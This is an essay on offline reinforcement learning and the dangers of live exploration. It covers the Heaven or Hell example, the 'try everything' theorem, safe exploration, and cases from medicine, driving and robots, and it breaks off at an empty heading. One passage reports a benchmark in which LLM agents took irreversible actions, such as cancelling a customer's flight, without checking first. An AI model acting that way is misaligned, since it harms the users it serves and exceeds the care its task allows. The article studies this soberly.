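# Learning from offline data when live exploration is dangerous: the reasons and the costs

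## Learning by trial and learning from records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow them. Researchers call the program an agent and everything outside it the environment. The agent usually learns by trial. It acts, observes what happens, adjusts, and acts again, often millions of times. This works well for board games, but it is a poor way to learn to treat patients or drive in traffic, where a bad move may kill someone. Offline reinforcement learning is one alternative. The agent receives a fixed set of records of what other people or machines did and what happened as a result, and it must learn how to act from those records alone before taking any action of its own.

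### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a chess position or a patient's blood pressure and test results. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. "Markov" means that the present state and action are assumed to contain everything that helps predict the next state and reward, so earlier history adds nothing. Hospital charts rarely contain enough information to satisfy this assumption. Most work on offline learning makes it anyway, as Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) acknowledge in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they also make it themselves.

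A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. It may name one action outright, or give probabilities, written π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. A good policy earns a high *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

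Each reward describes a single step, so an agent that considered only the next reward would take actions that are rewarding now even if they lead to large losses later. *Value functions* take later rewards into account. The value V(s) of a state s is the return an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows a given policy. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Q is more useful for choosing actions because it ranks those available in a state. An agent with an accurate Q-function for the best policy needs only to take the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

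The agent does not start with accurate numbers, of course. Q-learning, one of the basic methods, corrects them a little after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction and its current estimate for turning left is 5. It turns left, which uses a unit of battery (r = −1), and reaches a second junction where the best action has an estimate of 10. With γ = 0.9, this experience suggests that turning left is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is 3 more than the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the robot adds a tenth of that difference, so the new estimate is 5.3. The step is small because a single outcome may be partly due to luck. The 10 is also an estimate, and any error in it carries over into the estimate for turning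 left.

Learning from records is possible because the update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It does not matter who turned left or why, so the record could have come from a human driver or an older robot. The learner can also use the same record more than once. Applying the update to it again moves the estimate from 5.3 to 5.3 + 0.1 × (8 − 5.3) = 5.57, without the robot having to move again.

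### Why a learner explores

An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate can get stuck on a worse one. Suppose button A gives a reward of 1 on half of its presses, button B gives 1 on 80% of its presses, and both otherwise give 0. The agent presses each once and uses the average reward as its estimate. With probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, A gives a reward and B does not. A's average is then above zero and can never fall back to zero, while B's average is zero. The agent will therefore keep pressing A, receiving 0.3 less per press on average than it would from B, and it will never discover the mistake because it never tries B again.

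The remedy is *exploration*, which means taking actions partly to learn what they do. In the simplest scheme, the agent picks at random one time in ten. It then presses B about fifty times in a thousand even while B looks worthless, which is more than enough to show the mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes subtler schemes, including the upper confidence bound, in which the agent takes the action with the highest plausible reward. This leads it to try actions it has hardly tried before, since they could plausibly be very good. Such optimism suits an agent that will soon find out whether it was right. Agents that cannot find out are often pessimistic instead, and value an action at the low end of what the data allow.

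### Four ways to get the data

In *on-policy* learning, the strictest form of online learning, the agent updates its policy using only experience gathered with that policy. It must then act in the world with the updated policy to gather new experience before it can update again.

*Off-policy* learning makes fuller use of data. The agent stores its past experience in a replay buffer, and each update draws on what all its earlier policies did. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such methods usually still collect new data by acting with the latest policy. This also helps correct errors. If the agent greatly overestimates the value of an action, it will try that action, receive a lower reward than it expected, and lower the estimate.

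In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner never gets that correction. The records come from some *behaviour policy*, which may be a human, a machine or a mixture that nobody can reconstruct. The set of records stays fixed during training, and the new policy acts only once training has finished. The programming change can be trivial. Levine and colleagues show that ordinary Q-learning becomes an offline method if one loads the records into the buffer and sets the number of newly collected steps to zero, though they add that not every method works well when adapted this way. The goal is still the highest return when the policy acts for real. How close the learner can get depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the records include the situations the new policy would meet and the actions it would take.

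*Imitation learning* also starts from records, but it aims to reproduce what the recorded expert did. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of a person who steers a simulated agent around obstacles with a keyboard while the computer stores each state and the action chosen. The most common method, *behavioural cloning*, then treats the task as ordinary supervised learning, like learning to label photographs. It adjusts the policy until the action it predicts for each recorded state matches the one the person took. The data contain no rewards, which is convenient when nobody can say exactly what the reward should be. However, the method assumes that the expert acted well, so a policy that accurately copies a mediocre driver will also be mediocre.

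Imitation also has an online form, in which the learner can ask the expert for more guidance during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that such access is costly or impossible in many applications and that the offline form still dominates in practice.

The same records can often be used for either imitation or offline reinforcement learning, provided they include rewards. Prudencio and colleagues name two things that rewards should allow a learner to do. First, it can favour the good behaviour in a mixed set of records over the bad, although this is harder when chance affects the outcome, since a lucky decision looks like a good one. Second, it can join parts of different recorded sequences into a sequence that nobody carried out in full. Levine and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that has records of an onion and meat soup and of a carrot and cucumber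 soup, and could probably learn from them to make a soup with onions and carrots.

This advantage is less reliable in practice. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) reports that offline methods had won by a wide margin in some tasks that required this kind of joining, but that several other studies had found cloning better, even on records of imperfect behaviour. Its own experiments showed that carefully tuned offline reinforcement learning can beat cloning an expert with the same amount of data.

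Researchers use the terms "online" and "off-policy" differently. Levine and colleagues and Prudencio and colleagues treat them as separate arrangements. Rawat uses "off-policy" to describe whose actions are in the data and "online" to describe whether the learner's own actions keep adding to them, so an agent with a replay buffer is both. Rawat's usage is better where safety is at stake, because a half-trained policy endangers a patient by acting, regardless of what happens to the data afterwards.

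Most online training takes place in a simulator, where errors waste only computing time, so "online" does not mean "live". AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned from millions of games against itself. Rawat cites a rarer case of learning in the field, a hotel pricing system that kept updating its Q-values from real bookings while in operation, and contrasts it with DiDi's ride-hailing dispatch system, which learned its values from past trips before they went into use.

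A project can also move from one arrangement to another. The online shop Tmall had no accurate simulator of its customers, so the team first trained a pricing policy on the logged decisions of human specialists. They checked it against transactions held out of training, and only then ran it on live traffic for 15 to 30 days. Prudencio and colleagues recommend a similar order where live tuning is possible, since a policy that has learned from records is likely to be safer and cheaper to try out than a random one.

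### "Batch" and "offline"

Learning from a fixed set of records predates the popularity of the term "offline". *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) called it "batch mode" and estimated a Q-function from a set of recorded four-tuples of state, action, reward and next state. Riedmiller (2005) used both names for it, writing of "batch or off-line Reinforcement Learning" in a paper that proposed storing all past transitions and reusing them every time a neural network updated its Q-function.

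The term "batch" is ambiguous. In machine learning generally, it can also mean a portion of data that an algorithm processes before fetching the next, whether or not the total supply is fixed. Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller (2012) explain in *Batch Reinforcement Learning* that the field began with the task of learning the best possible policy from a fixed set of known transitions, but that its algorithms adapt easily to an agent that interacts while it learns. They therefore distinguished "pure" from "growing" batch learning. Pure batch learning, which most people now call offline reinforcement learning, uses a set of records that never increases. In growing batch learning, the learner trains on the records it has, uses the resulting policy to collect more, and resumes training on the new data. Levine and colleagues preferred "offline" to avoid the confusion, though recent surveys still give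 "batch" as a synonym.

Growing-batch learning fits some dangerous settings better than fully online or fully offline learning. *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a version with few cycles and a large amount of new data in each, and mentions clinical trials and self-driving vehicles as settings where updating a policy after every few observations is impractical, or perhaps unsafe. A new policy acts between rounds of training, so the method is not strictly offline, but the pauses between rounds mean that someone can examine each policy before it is used.

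### A hospital's records

In an invented example, a hospital has treated 1,004 patients for the same illness. The doctors made a single choice for each patient, between a low, medium and high dose of a drug, and later noted whether the patient recovered.

| Dose | Times given | Recoveries | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 540 | 60% |
| Medium | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| High | 4 | 4 | 100% |

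This is one of the simplest problems in reinforcement learning. We treat all patients as being in the same state, which is medically unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic short. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. There is only one decision per patient, so the Q-learning update has no next-state term, and the Q-value of a dose is the probability that a patient recovers on it. Single-decision problems like this are called *bandits*, after the slot machine. The two buttons above were another example.

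The behaviour policy here is the doctors' habit of giving the low dose to about 90% of patients, the medium dose to 10%, and the high dose to 0.4%. Under that policy 614 patients (61.2%) recovered, and a new policy should do better. Behavioural cloning would copy the doctors' habit without using the two right-hand columns of the table. An online learner would give the high dose to some more patients and count the recoveries. A learner confined to the file has only four high-dose cases and must recommend a dose without collecting more.

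## Why an agent that must try everything cannot be safe

If the hospital's high dose is poisonous, an online learner that tries it on more patients will kill some of them before its estimate falls. The general argument against learning this way has three premises:

- An agent that knows nothing about its environment can be certain of eventually doing well only if it tries every option.
- Some errors are irreversible. They lead into a *trap*, a set of situations that the agent cannot leave once it has entered, such as a wrecked machine or a dead patient.
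- The agent cannot tell beforehand which options lead into traps.

If these premises are all true, an agent that guarantees success will eventually do something it cannot undo. Anyone who disputes this conclusion has to dispute at least one premise, and each premise is true in some settings and false in others.

### Heaven or Hell

The smallest example has two actions, α and β, and two possible worlds. In world 1, α leads to "hell", where every reward is 0 forever, and β leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1 forever. In world 2, the outcomes are swapped. The agent does not know which world it is in and cannot undo its first choice. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), takes this example from earlier work by Marcus Hutter. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven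 or Hell" problem.

The usual measure of failure is *regret*, which is the total reward that the best policy for that world would have earned, minus the total that the agent earned. Over T steps the best policy earns T. Let p be the probability that the agent takes α on the first step. It has seen nothing yet, so p is the same in both worlds, and its expected regret is

world 1: pT

world 2: (1 − p)T

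These two losses add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. An agent that always takes α loses T in world 1 and nothing in world 2. An agent that tosses a coin loses T/2 on average in each world, and no agent can guarantee a lower average loss. Over 1,000 steps, that average is 500, but each run of the coin-tossing agent ends either in heaven, with no loss, or in hell, with a loss of 1,000. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the agent has nothing to learn from until after it has made the irreversible choice.

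Theorists normally want regret to be *sublinear* in T, meaning that the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the agent gains experience. Here the guaranteed loss per step stays at one half however long the agent runs.

Letting an agent refuse to act protects it from disaster but does not restore the guarantee. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) analysed a model with this option. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a certain reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose an arbitrarily large amount when the input is unfamiliar. Suppose there are 100 rounds of very unfamiliar inputs and two equally likely worlds. Committing earns 1 per round in the good world and loses 99 per round in the bad one. An agent that always abstains falls 100 short of the best possible total in the good world and 0 short in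 the bad one, an average of 50. Abstaining reveals nothing about which world the agent is in, so if it ever commits, it must first do so without knowing. That first attempt alone loses 99 in the bad world, which averages 49.5 across the two.

### Ergodicity

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming there are no traps. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines an environment as *ergodic* if the agent can reach any state from any other under some policy, which means roughly that the agent can eventually recover from any mistake.

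The way standard algorithms explore makes their guarantees depend on ergodicity, the assumption that there is a way back from every state. R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward for anything it does not yet know well, so the agent heads for whatever it has not seen. If the agent can always get back from a disappointing state, each detour loses a limited amount of reward, and over a long enough run the total loss hardly matters. Without a way back, the agent can lose all its later rewards in one detour. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own from a crash. The assumption does hold for a video game that restarts after every loss, and many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning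 come from games.

Moldovan and Abbeel propose exploring only with δ-safe policies, under which an agent recalled at any time can return to its starting point with probability at least δ. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that it can check quickly. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get trapped in any crater. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in one. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced the uncertainty in its map, measured as entropy, by 3,214. The explorer with a 98% chance of return reduced it by 7,680, and one with a 70% chance reduced it by 35,975. Both learned more than the ordinary explorer because a stuck rover learns very little. Complete safety,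 with δ = 1, was not possible on this terrain.

"Ergodic" has a second meaning that is also relevant to safety. In this sense, a reward process is ergodic if the long-run average of a single agent equals the average over many agents at one moment. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for every time step. A safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The direct route earns more per trip on average, at 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points. However, the risk of destruction accumulates over repeated trips, so a robot that always takes this route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. It completes 99 deliveries on average, worth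 8,910 points, and a robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Heaven or Hell shows that no agent can guarantee low regret in every world, so that standard may be too strict. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined a more lenient one, *asymptotic optimality*, which ignores past errors and requires only that the agent eventually act as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. They also pointed out how lenient this is. An agent that walks into hell counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there.

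In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that even this standard is dangerous. In their setting, the agent chooses actions forever, with no restarts, and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. The environment can be any whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. It need not be a Markov decision process, and it may contain traps or change its behaviour over time. The value of a policy is its discounted future reward, scaled so that receiving the highest reward at every step gives a value of 1.

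An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the best achievable value and its own shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero, which permits serious errors forever as long as they become rare. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 on two thirds of presses and another on one third. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pressing the better button at each step must approach 1. A weakly optimal agent only needs its share of presses on the worse button to fall towards zero.

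The theorem also assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal rewards forever, an assumption called *No Heaven*. Maximal rewards may still come repeatedly, as long as they do not fill almost all of the future that the agent cares about. Without this assumption, an agent could secure near-maximal rewards forever and then have no reason to look for anything better.

The core of the proof is the *Try Everything* lemma. By this lemma, if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent keeps encountering a situation it can recognise, it will follow every fixed plan that a computer could carry out from there, for any chosen number of steps, infinitely many times.

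Suppose a robot keeps passing the same lever but, after seven pulls with no good result, never pulls it again. Now suppose there is a second world identical to the real one until the eighth pull, after which every reward is maximal forever. A computer could simulate this second world, so the agent's guarantee must cover it. The robot never makes the eighth pull, so its experience is the same in both worlds and it cannot tell them apart. In the second world, pulling the lever has a value of 1, but the robot keeps getting what it gets in the real world, which by assumption stays below 1. The gap is there every time the robot passes the lever and never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning rules out stopping after any number of pulls. The proof extends to plans of several steps by adding one step at a time.

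The rest of the argument uses the same arithmetic as the delivery robot example. Suppose some plan, started from a recurring situation, destroys the agent with probability at least ε. The agent will try that plan repeatedly, and its chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance is at most about 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.005% after 10,000. So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point after which no recognisable opportunity for destruction keeps recurring. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, for which such opportunities may still recur, but not in any lasting share of the agent's time.

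Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. The theorem holds for any event, so "destroyed" could also be replaced with "a patient dies", which matters more for this subject than the fate of the agent. "Incapacitated" means that the event has become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues reason that an advanced agent in the real world that could not destroy itself if it tried would have lost much of its power to act, and they compare it to a patient whose hospital does not allow pens. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program. It also describes some good engineering unfairly, since a robot arm that physically cannot reach the people around it counts as incapacitated with respect to harming them but may still do useful work.

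The theorem is not vacuous, because some agents can meet the standard. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, at least with computable discounting. Later, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) described Inq, an agent that meets the standard by exploring at random times, more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues add that Inq and the other agents known to be asymptotically optimal try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

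*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) warned that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case there is treasure inside. Leike's thesis credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the observation that an agent either falls into a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues later proved this.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

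An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each way the world might be (its *prior*), updates these probabilities on evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected value. It may reasonably decide to stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues give an example.

One action always pays 1/2. A second action pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming and 1/4 to its having come already, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later dates. The discount factor is 0.9. Taking the dependable action forever has a value of 0.5. The agent could instead try the other action once at the start, and return to the dependable one if it pays nothing. The value of this is

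0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5875

so it is worth exploring. Now suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every date up to then, and the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103. One more try is now worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent goes back to the dependable action for good. If the date happens to be step 150, it will earn half of what it could have earned for the rest of time and never find out.

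The agent in this example faces no danger. It stops only because the expected loss from another try exceeds the expected gain, and a risk of destruction would strengthen the case for stopping. But the result depends entirely on the prior. In a forum post about *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen answers a reader who asks why Bayesian optimality is not the solution. He replies that almost any policy is optimal under some prior, so we learn little about how much an agent will explore from knowing that it is Bayes-optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs "dogmatic" priors under which an agent never explores as long as its expected reward stays above a set level. A prior can also make a dangerous action rational, such as jumping off a cliff when the agent assigns a high probability to treasure at the bottom.

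### Objections

#### "Nobody needs an agent that works in every computable world"

The class of all computable environments includes worlds where the laws of physics change next Tuesday. A reader of Cohen's post objected that people know this will not happen, so they can do well without trying everything. Cohen replied that people are only fairly sure about physics, and that more ordinary uncertainties still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

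No computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal over this whole class, so the strong version of the theorem applies only to ideal agents that nobody could run. It also puts no limit on when the destruction happens, which might be long after the machine would have worn out.

I think the objection defeats a literal reading of the theorem but not the argument behind it. The proof does not use most of the strange worlds. It needs only the real world and copies of it in which some untried action turns out to be wonderful. Prior knowledge helps if it rules out those copies. It rules out the ones in which jumping off a roof leads to flying, which Cohen and colleagues say one of them wondered about as a child. But pharmacology leaves open both that the high dose works better and that it is toxic, and those possibilities are why someone would want to run the trial. Many other dangerous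 experiments are also too plausible for prior knowledge to rule out.

#### "Real agents can generalise"

A driver does not need to hit every tree to learn that hitting trees is bad. If similar situations have similar outcomes, an agent can recognize some dangerous options before trying them.

There are proofs that this works. Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward for committing changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar, that committing is beneficial on fully familiar inputs, and that abstaining is always safe. If the inputs also come independently from one fixed distribution, their algorithm achieves sublinear regret. It commits only when an input is familiar enough and the evidence so far does not show that committing is harmful. The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of features that describe an input, so it is most useful when there are few features. *Computationally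 efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves a similar kind of result for agents that move between states. The agent enters a state only after using measurements from other states to certify it as safe. Within a limited number of moves, the safe region expands until there is little left to learn.

These results remove the need to try everything, but each relies on knowledge the agent did not get by exploring, namely that outcomes change gradually and that there is a safe place to start. A drug that is harmless at one dose and lethal at a slightly higher one would violate the first assumption, and the agent might not discover this until it had given a lethal dose.

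Knowledge does not guarantee caution either. Agents built on large language models know a great deal about the world before they take their first action. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of these agents on 263 pairs of simulated office and travel tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask a question in the other, where a single change has made acting wrong. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before checking whether there was a replacement. They could have checked first at no risk, unlike the agent in Heaven or Hell. Stronger models have come out since, but the study found that skill at ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to knowing when to stop.

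#### "Good performance is enough"

The theorem applies to agents that must approach the best possible performance. A hospital might instead settle for the medium dose, under which 70% of patients recovered, and never give the high dose again. By exploring less, it might miss a better treatment, which many people would consider acceptable.

This is the most useful objection because it describes what careful institutions already do. However, the hospital can settle for the medium dose only because it has a hundred cases showing the dose is tolerable. Heaven or Hell has no tolerable option, so an agent that seeks only "good" results has to gamble like any other. Modest aims reduce exploration when the agent already knows of something acceptable. When a reader asked Cohen which weaker guarantees would still be useful, he had no general answer. He suggested only his paper's guarantee for an agent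 that leaves exploration to a mentor, a trusted person or system that chooses actions for it.

### Where the missing knowledge can come from

Every way around this argument gives the agent something it could not safely have learned by itself. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions behind existing guarantees roughly as follows. Some theorists assume that every error is recoverable, which is itself substantial knowledge about the world. Others give the agent prior knowledge, such as an exact list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe, and a few let it ask for help. A simulator can also supply knowledge, if someone understands the real system well enough to build one. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover started with a rough height map made from orbit and could measure ground height from a distance, so it could judge many slopes before driving onto them.

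Recorded data are another source of information. In Heaven or Hell, a single record showing that someone took α and got nothing from then on is enough for the agent to choose β and have no regret. That person suffered a real loss, but the agent does not need to repeat it. This works because a bad result for α proves that β is good, which is true in few problems. The hospital's 900 low-dose cases, for example, do not prove whether the high dose is good or bad.

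## Where live exploration is too costly or dangerous

An agent that can explore cheaply and safely usually should. The case for learning only from records therefore depends on what is wrong with exploring in a particular setting. Five obstacles are common:

- An error may injure someone irreversibly. Nothing the agent learns afterwards helps a patient who died of an exploratory dose.
- The person the agent acts on may not have agreed to an experiment. This is an objection even if no harm follows, but permission removes it.
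- The risk may fall on third parties, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car, whom nobody can ask.
- An error may wreck equipment.
- Exploration may be harmless but too slow or expensive. At five seconds per attempt, a robot needs 58 days of non-stop work for a million attempts.

An owner can estimate the cost of broken equipment or lost time and decide whether the knowledge is worth it. But injury, missing consent and danger to bystanders limit what anyone may do to other people, however useful the results would be. A robot arm behind a fence can damage only itself and the objects it handles, while the same arm in a nursing home can break someone's hip.

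| Setting | Main obstacle | Existing records | Live exploration by an untested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Irreversible injury, consent | Hospital charts, trial data | Forbidden where errors can injure |
| Driving | Third parties | Logs of human and automated driving | Unacceptable in traffic, expensive on a closed road |
| Robots behind a fence | Slowness, wear | Logged attempts, human demonstrations | Merely expensive |
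| Industrial plant | Equipment, lost production | Years of sensor readings | Expensive, and forbidden near hazardous limits |
| Systems that talk to users | Consent, harm that is hard to see | Conversations and ratings | Cheap and common |

### Medicine

A half-trained policy cannot safely treat patients because its Q-values are still mostly initial guesses, so its choices are close to random. Even with better estimates, an agent that keeps exploring can harm patients. Suppose the hospital's high dose really cures only 40% of patients, the four recoveries on file were luck, and an online learner picks a dose at random for one patient in ten. Over 1,000 patients, it picks the high dose this way about 33 times, and about 10 of those patients fail to recover who would have recovered on the medium dose. If the exploration rate stays fixed, about 10 more fail to recover for the same reason among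 the next 1,000, even though it is already clear that the medium dose works better.

Hospitals also have too few patients for most trial-and-error methods. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of training, while MIMIC-IV, a public database from one Boston hospital, covers over 65,000 intensive-care patients. Its records include vital signs, test results, drugs and deaths. Researchers have used these and similar records to learn policies for treating conditions such as sepsis.

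The distinction in reinforcement learning between exploring and taking the best-known action is much like the one in research ethics between research and medical practice. The *Belmont Report* (1979), written by a US national commission, defined practice as intervention designed solely for the good of the individual patient, and research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. An exploratory dose is closer to research, because the agent gives it partly to learn something that will help later patients. The commission asked for informed consent, a justified balance of risks and benefits, and fair selection of subjects, none of which are part of ordinary exploration algorithms.

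Doctors do experiment on patients, in randomised trials where chance decides who gets which treatment. In his influential paper *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), Benjamin Freedman argued that such trials are compatible with a doctor's duty to give each patient the best treatment available, provided there is *clinical equipoise*. This means that the expert community genuinely disagrees about which treatment is better, even if an individual doctor prefers one. Since each treatment has informed supporters, no patient is worse off by the standards of competent medicine. The hospital's low and medium doses could well be in clinical equipoise.

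A half-trained policy may choose a treatment that no expert would defend, and because its behaviour changes with every update, nobody can tell patients what they are agreeing to. A trial protocol, by contrast, fixes the treatments or the rule for assigning them, and an ethics committee reviews it before the first patient enrols. In many large trials, an independent board also watches the results and can recommend stopping.

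Trials approach unfamiliar doses in small steps. In the "3+3" design, common in early cancer trials, doctors give a dose to three patients. If none has a serious toxic reaction, they move to the next dose. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose and move up only if all three are well. Two or more reactions end the escalation. At a dose that seriously harms half of patients, the chance of moving up is

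0.5³ + (3 × 0.5³) × 0.5³ ≈ 0.17

so the design usually stops there, after exposing at most six people. It still harms some of them, and it relies on toxicity rising gradually between doses, which is the kind of prior knowledge that the safe-exploration proofs also needed.

Avoiding experiments can also kill people. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors certain drugs because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported a randomised trial of two of these drugs. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The trial exposed patients to a harmful treatment, but doctors were already prescribing it without a comparison group that would have shown the harm.

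Some trials have used a learning rule to assign patients. Bartlett and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, tested a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. They assigned babies by a "play-the-winner" scheme, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment, a random draw assigns the next baby, and each result adds a ball for whichever treatment it favours. The first baby went on the machine and lived. The second then had a one-in-three chance of conventional care, received it, and died. Ten more babies went on the machine and all survived. The rule protected patients well, but many doctors found a comparison with a single control patient unconvincing. In a later British trial of conventional design, run in the 1990s with 185 babies, 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional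 care died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to the machine.

Miller and Brody (2003) argue in *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise* that requiring equipoise wrongly applies the ethics of treatment to research, which has a different purpose. On their view, a study can be ethical without equipoise if it is valuable, limits its risks and does not exploit its participants. This would permit more experiments, but it would still not justify letting an untrained policy choose drug doses, because limiting the risk requires knowing roughly what the policy will do.

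Medical experiments can use live exploration when every action is mild. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes an online learner that decides up to five times a day whether to send a phone user a suggestion to walk. A bad choice is likely to irritate the user, who then ignores later messages. Live exploration in medicine is therefore ruled out only for actions that can do serious harm and that nobody has vetted.

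### Driving

An experimental car endangers other road users, who cannot consent to the risk as a passenger can. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. The car was not trying out manoeuvres to learn from them. A policy that did so would need its supervisor to intervene far more often, and any of those interventions might come too late.

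Exploration in a real car is possible when the task is simple enough. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall and colleagues (2018) had a car learn by trial and error to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, which took only a handful of attempts. A safety driver took control whenever the car strayed, and the reward was the distance it had driven before the driver stepped in. The method depends on a person having time to correct the car's errors. A safety driver has that time when the car drifts out of its lane at low speed, but not when it misjudges a gap in oncoming traffic.

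Driving data is plentiful. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, around 570 hours, with the paths of the surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Driverless cars now add to such logs at scale. Kusano and colleagues (2025) analysed crashes over 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. A company can train the next version of its driving policy on such logs and test it before release, which resembles growing-batch learning. Each new version still exposes the public to some risk, but it has been tested and does not steer at random.

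### Robots

For a robot arm in a laboratory, the obstacle to live exploration is usually time. Kalashnikov and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, used seven arms over four months to collect 580,000 attempts at picking up objects. A policy trained on those records alone picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. After another 28,000 attempts in which the robots used the policy as it learned, it succeeded 96% of the time. The extra attempts added about 5% to the data and cut the failure rate by more than two thirds. There is little reason to rule out such practice when a failed grasp only drops a plastic cup.

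Recorded data is attractive in robotics because laboratories can share it. The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) pooled over a million recorded sequences from 22 types of robot, far more than most single laboratories could collect. In many of them a person steered the robot, which makes them suitable for imitation learning. A laboratory that starts from this collection can save its own robots for practice that nobody else has recorded.

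Live exploration is harder to justify when the robot works among people. A heavy machine can injure someone while it tests an unfamiliar movement, and a warehouse visitor, like a pedestrian, has not agreed to that risk. Limits on speed and force can make exploration acceptable again, but they also prevent the robot from learning about faster or stronger movements.

### Industrial plant

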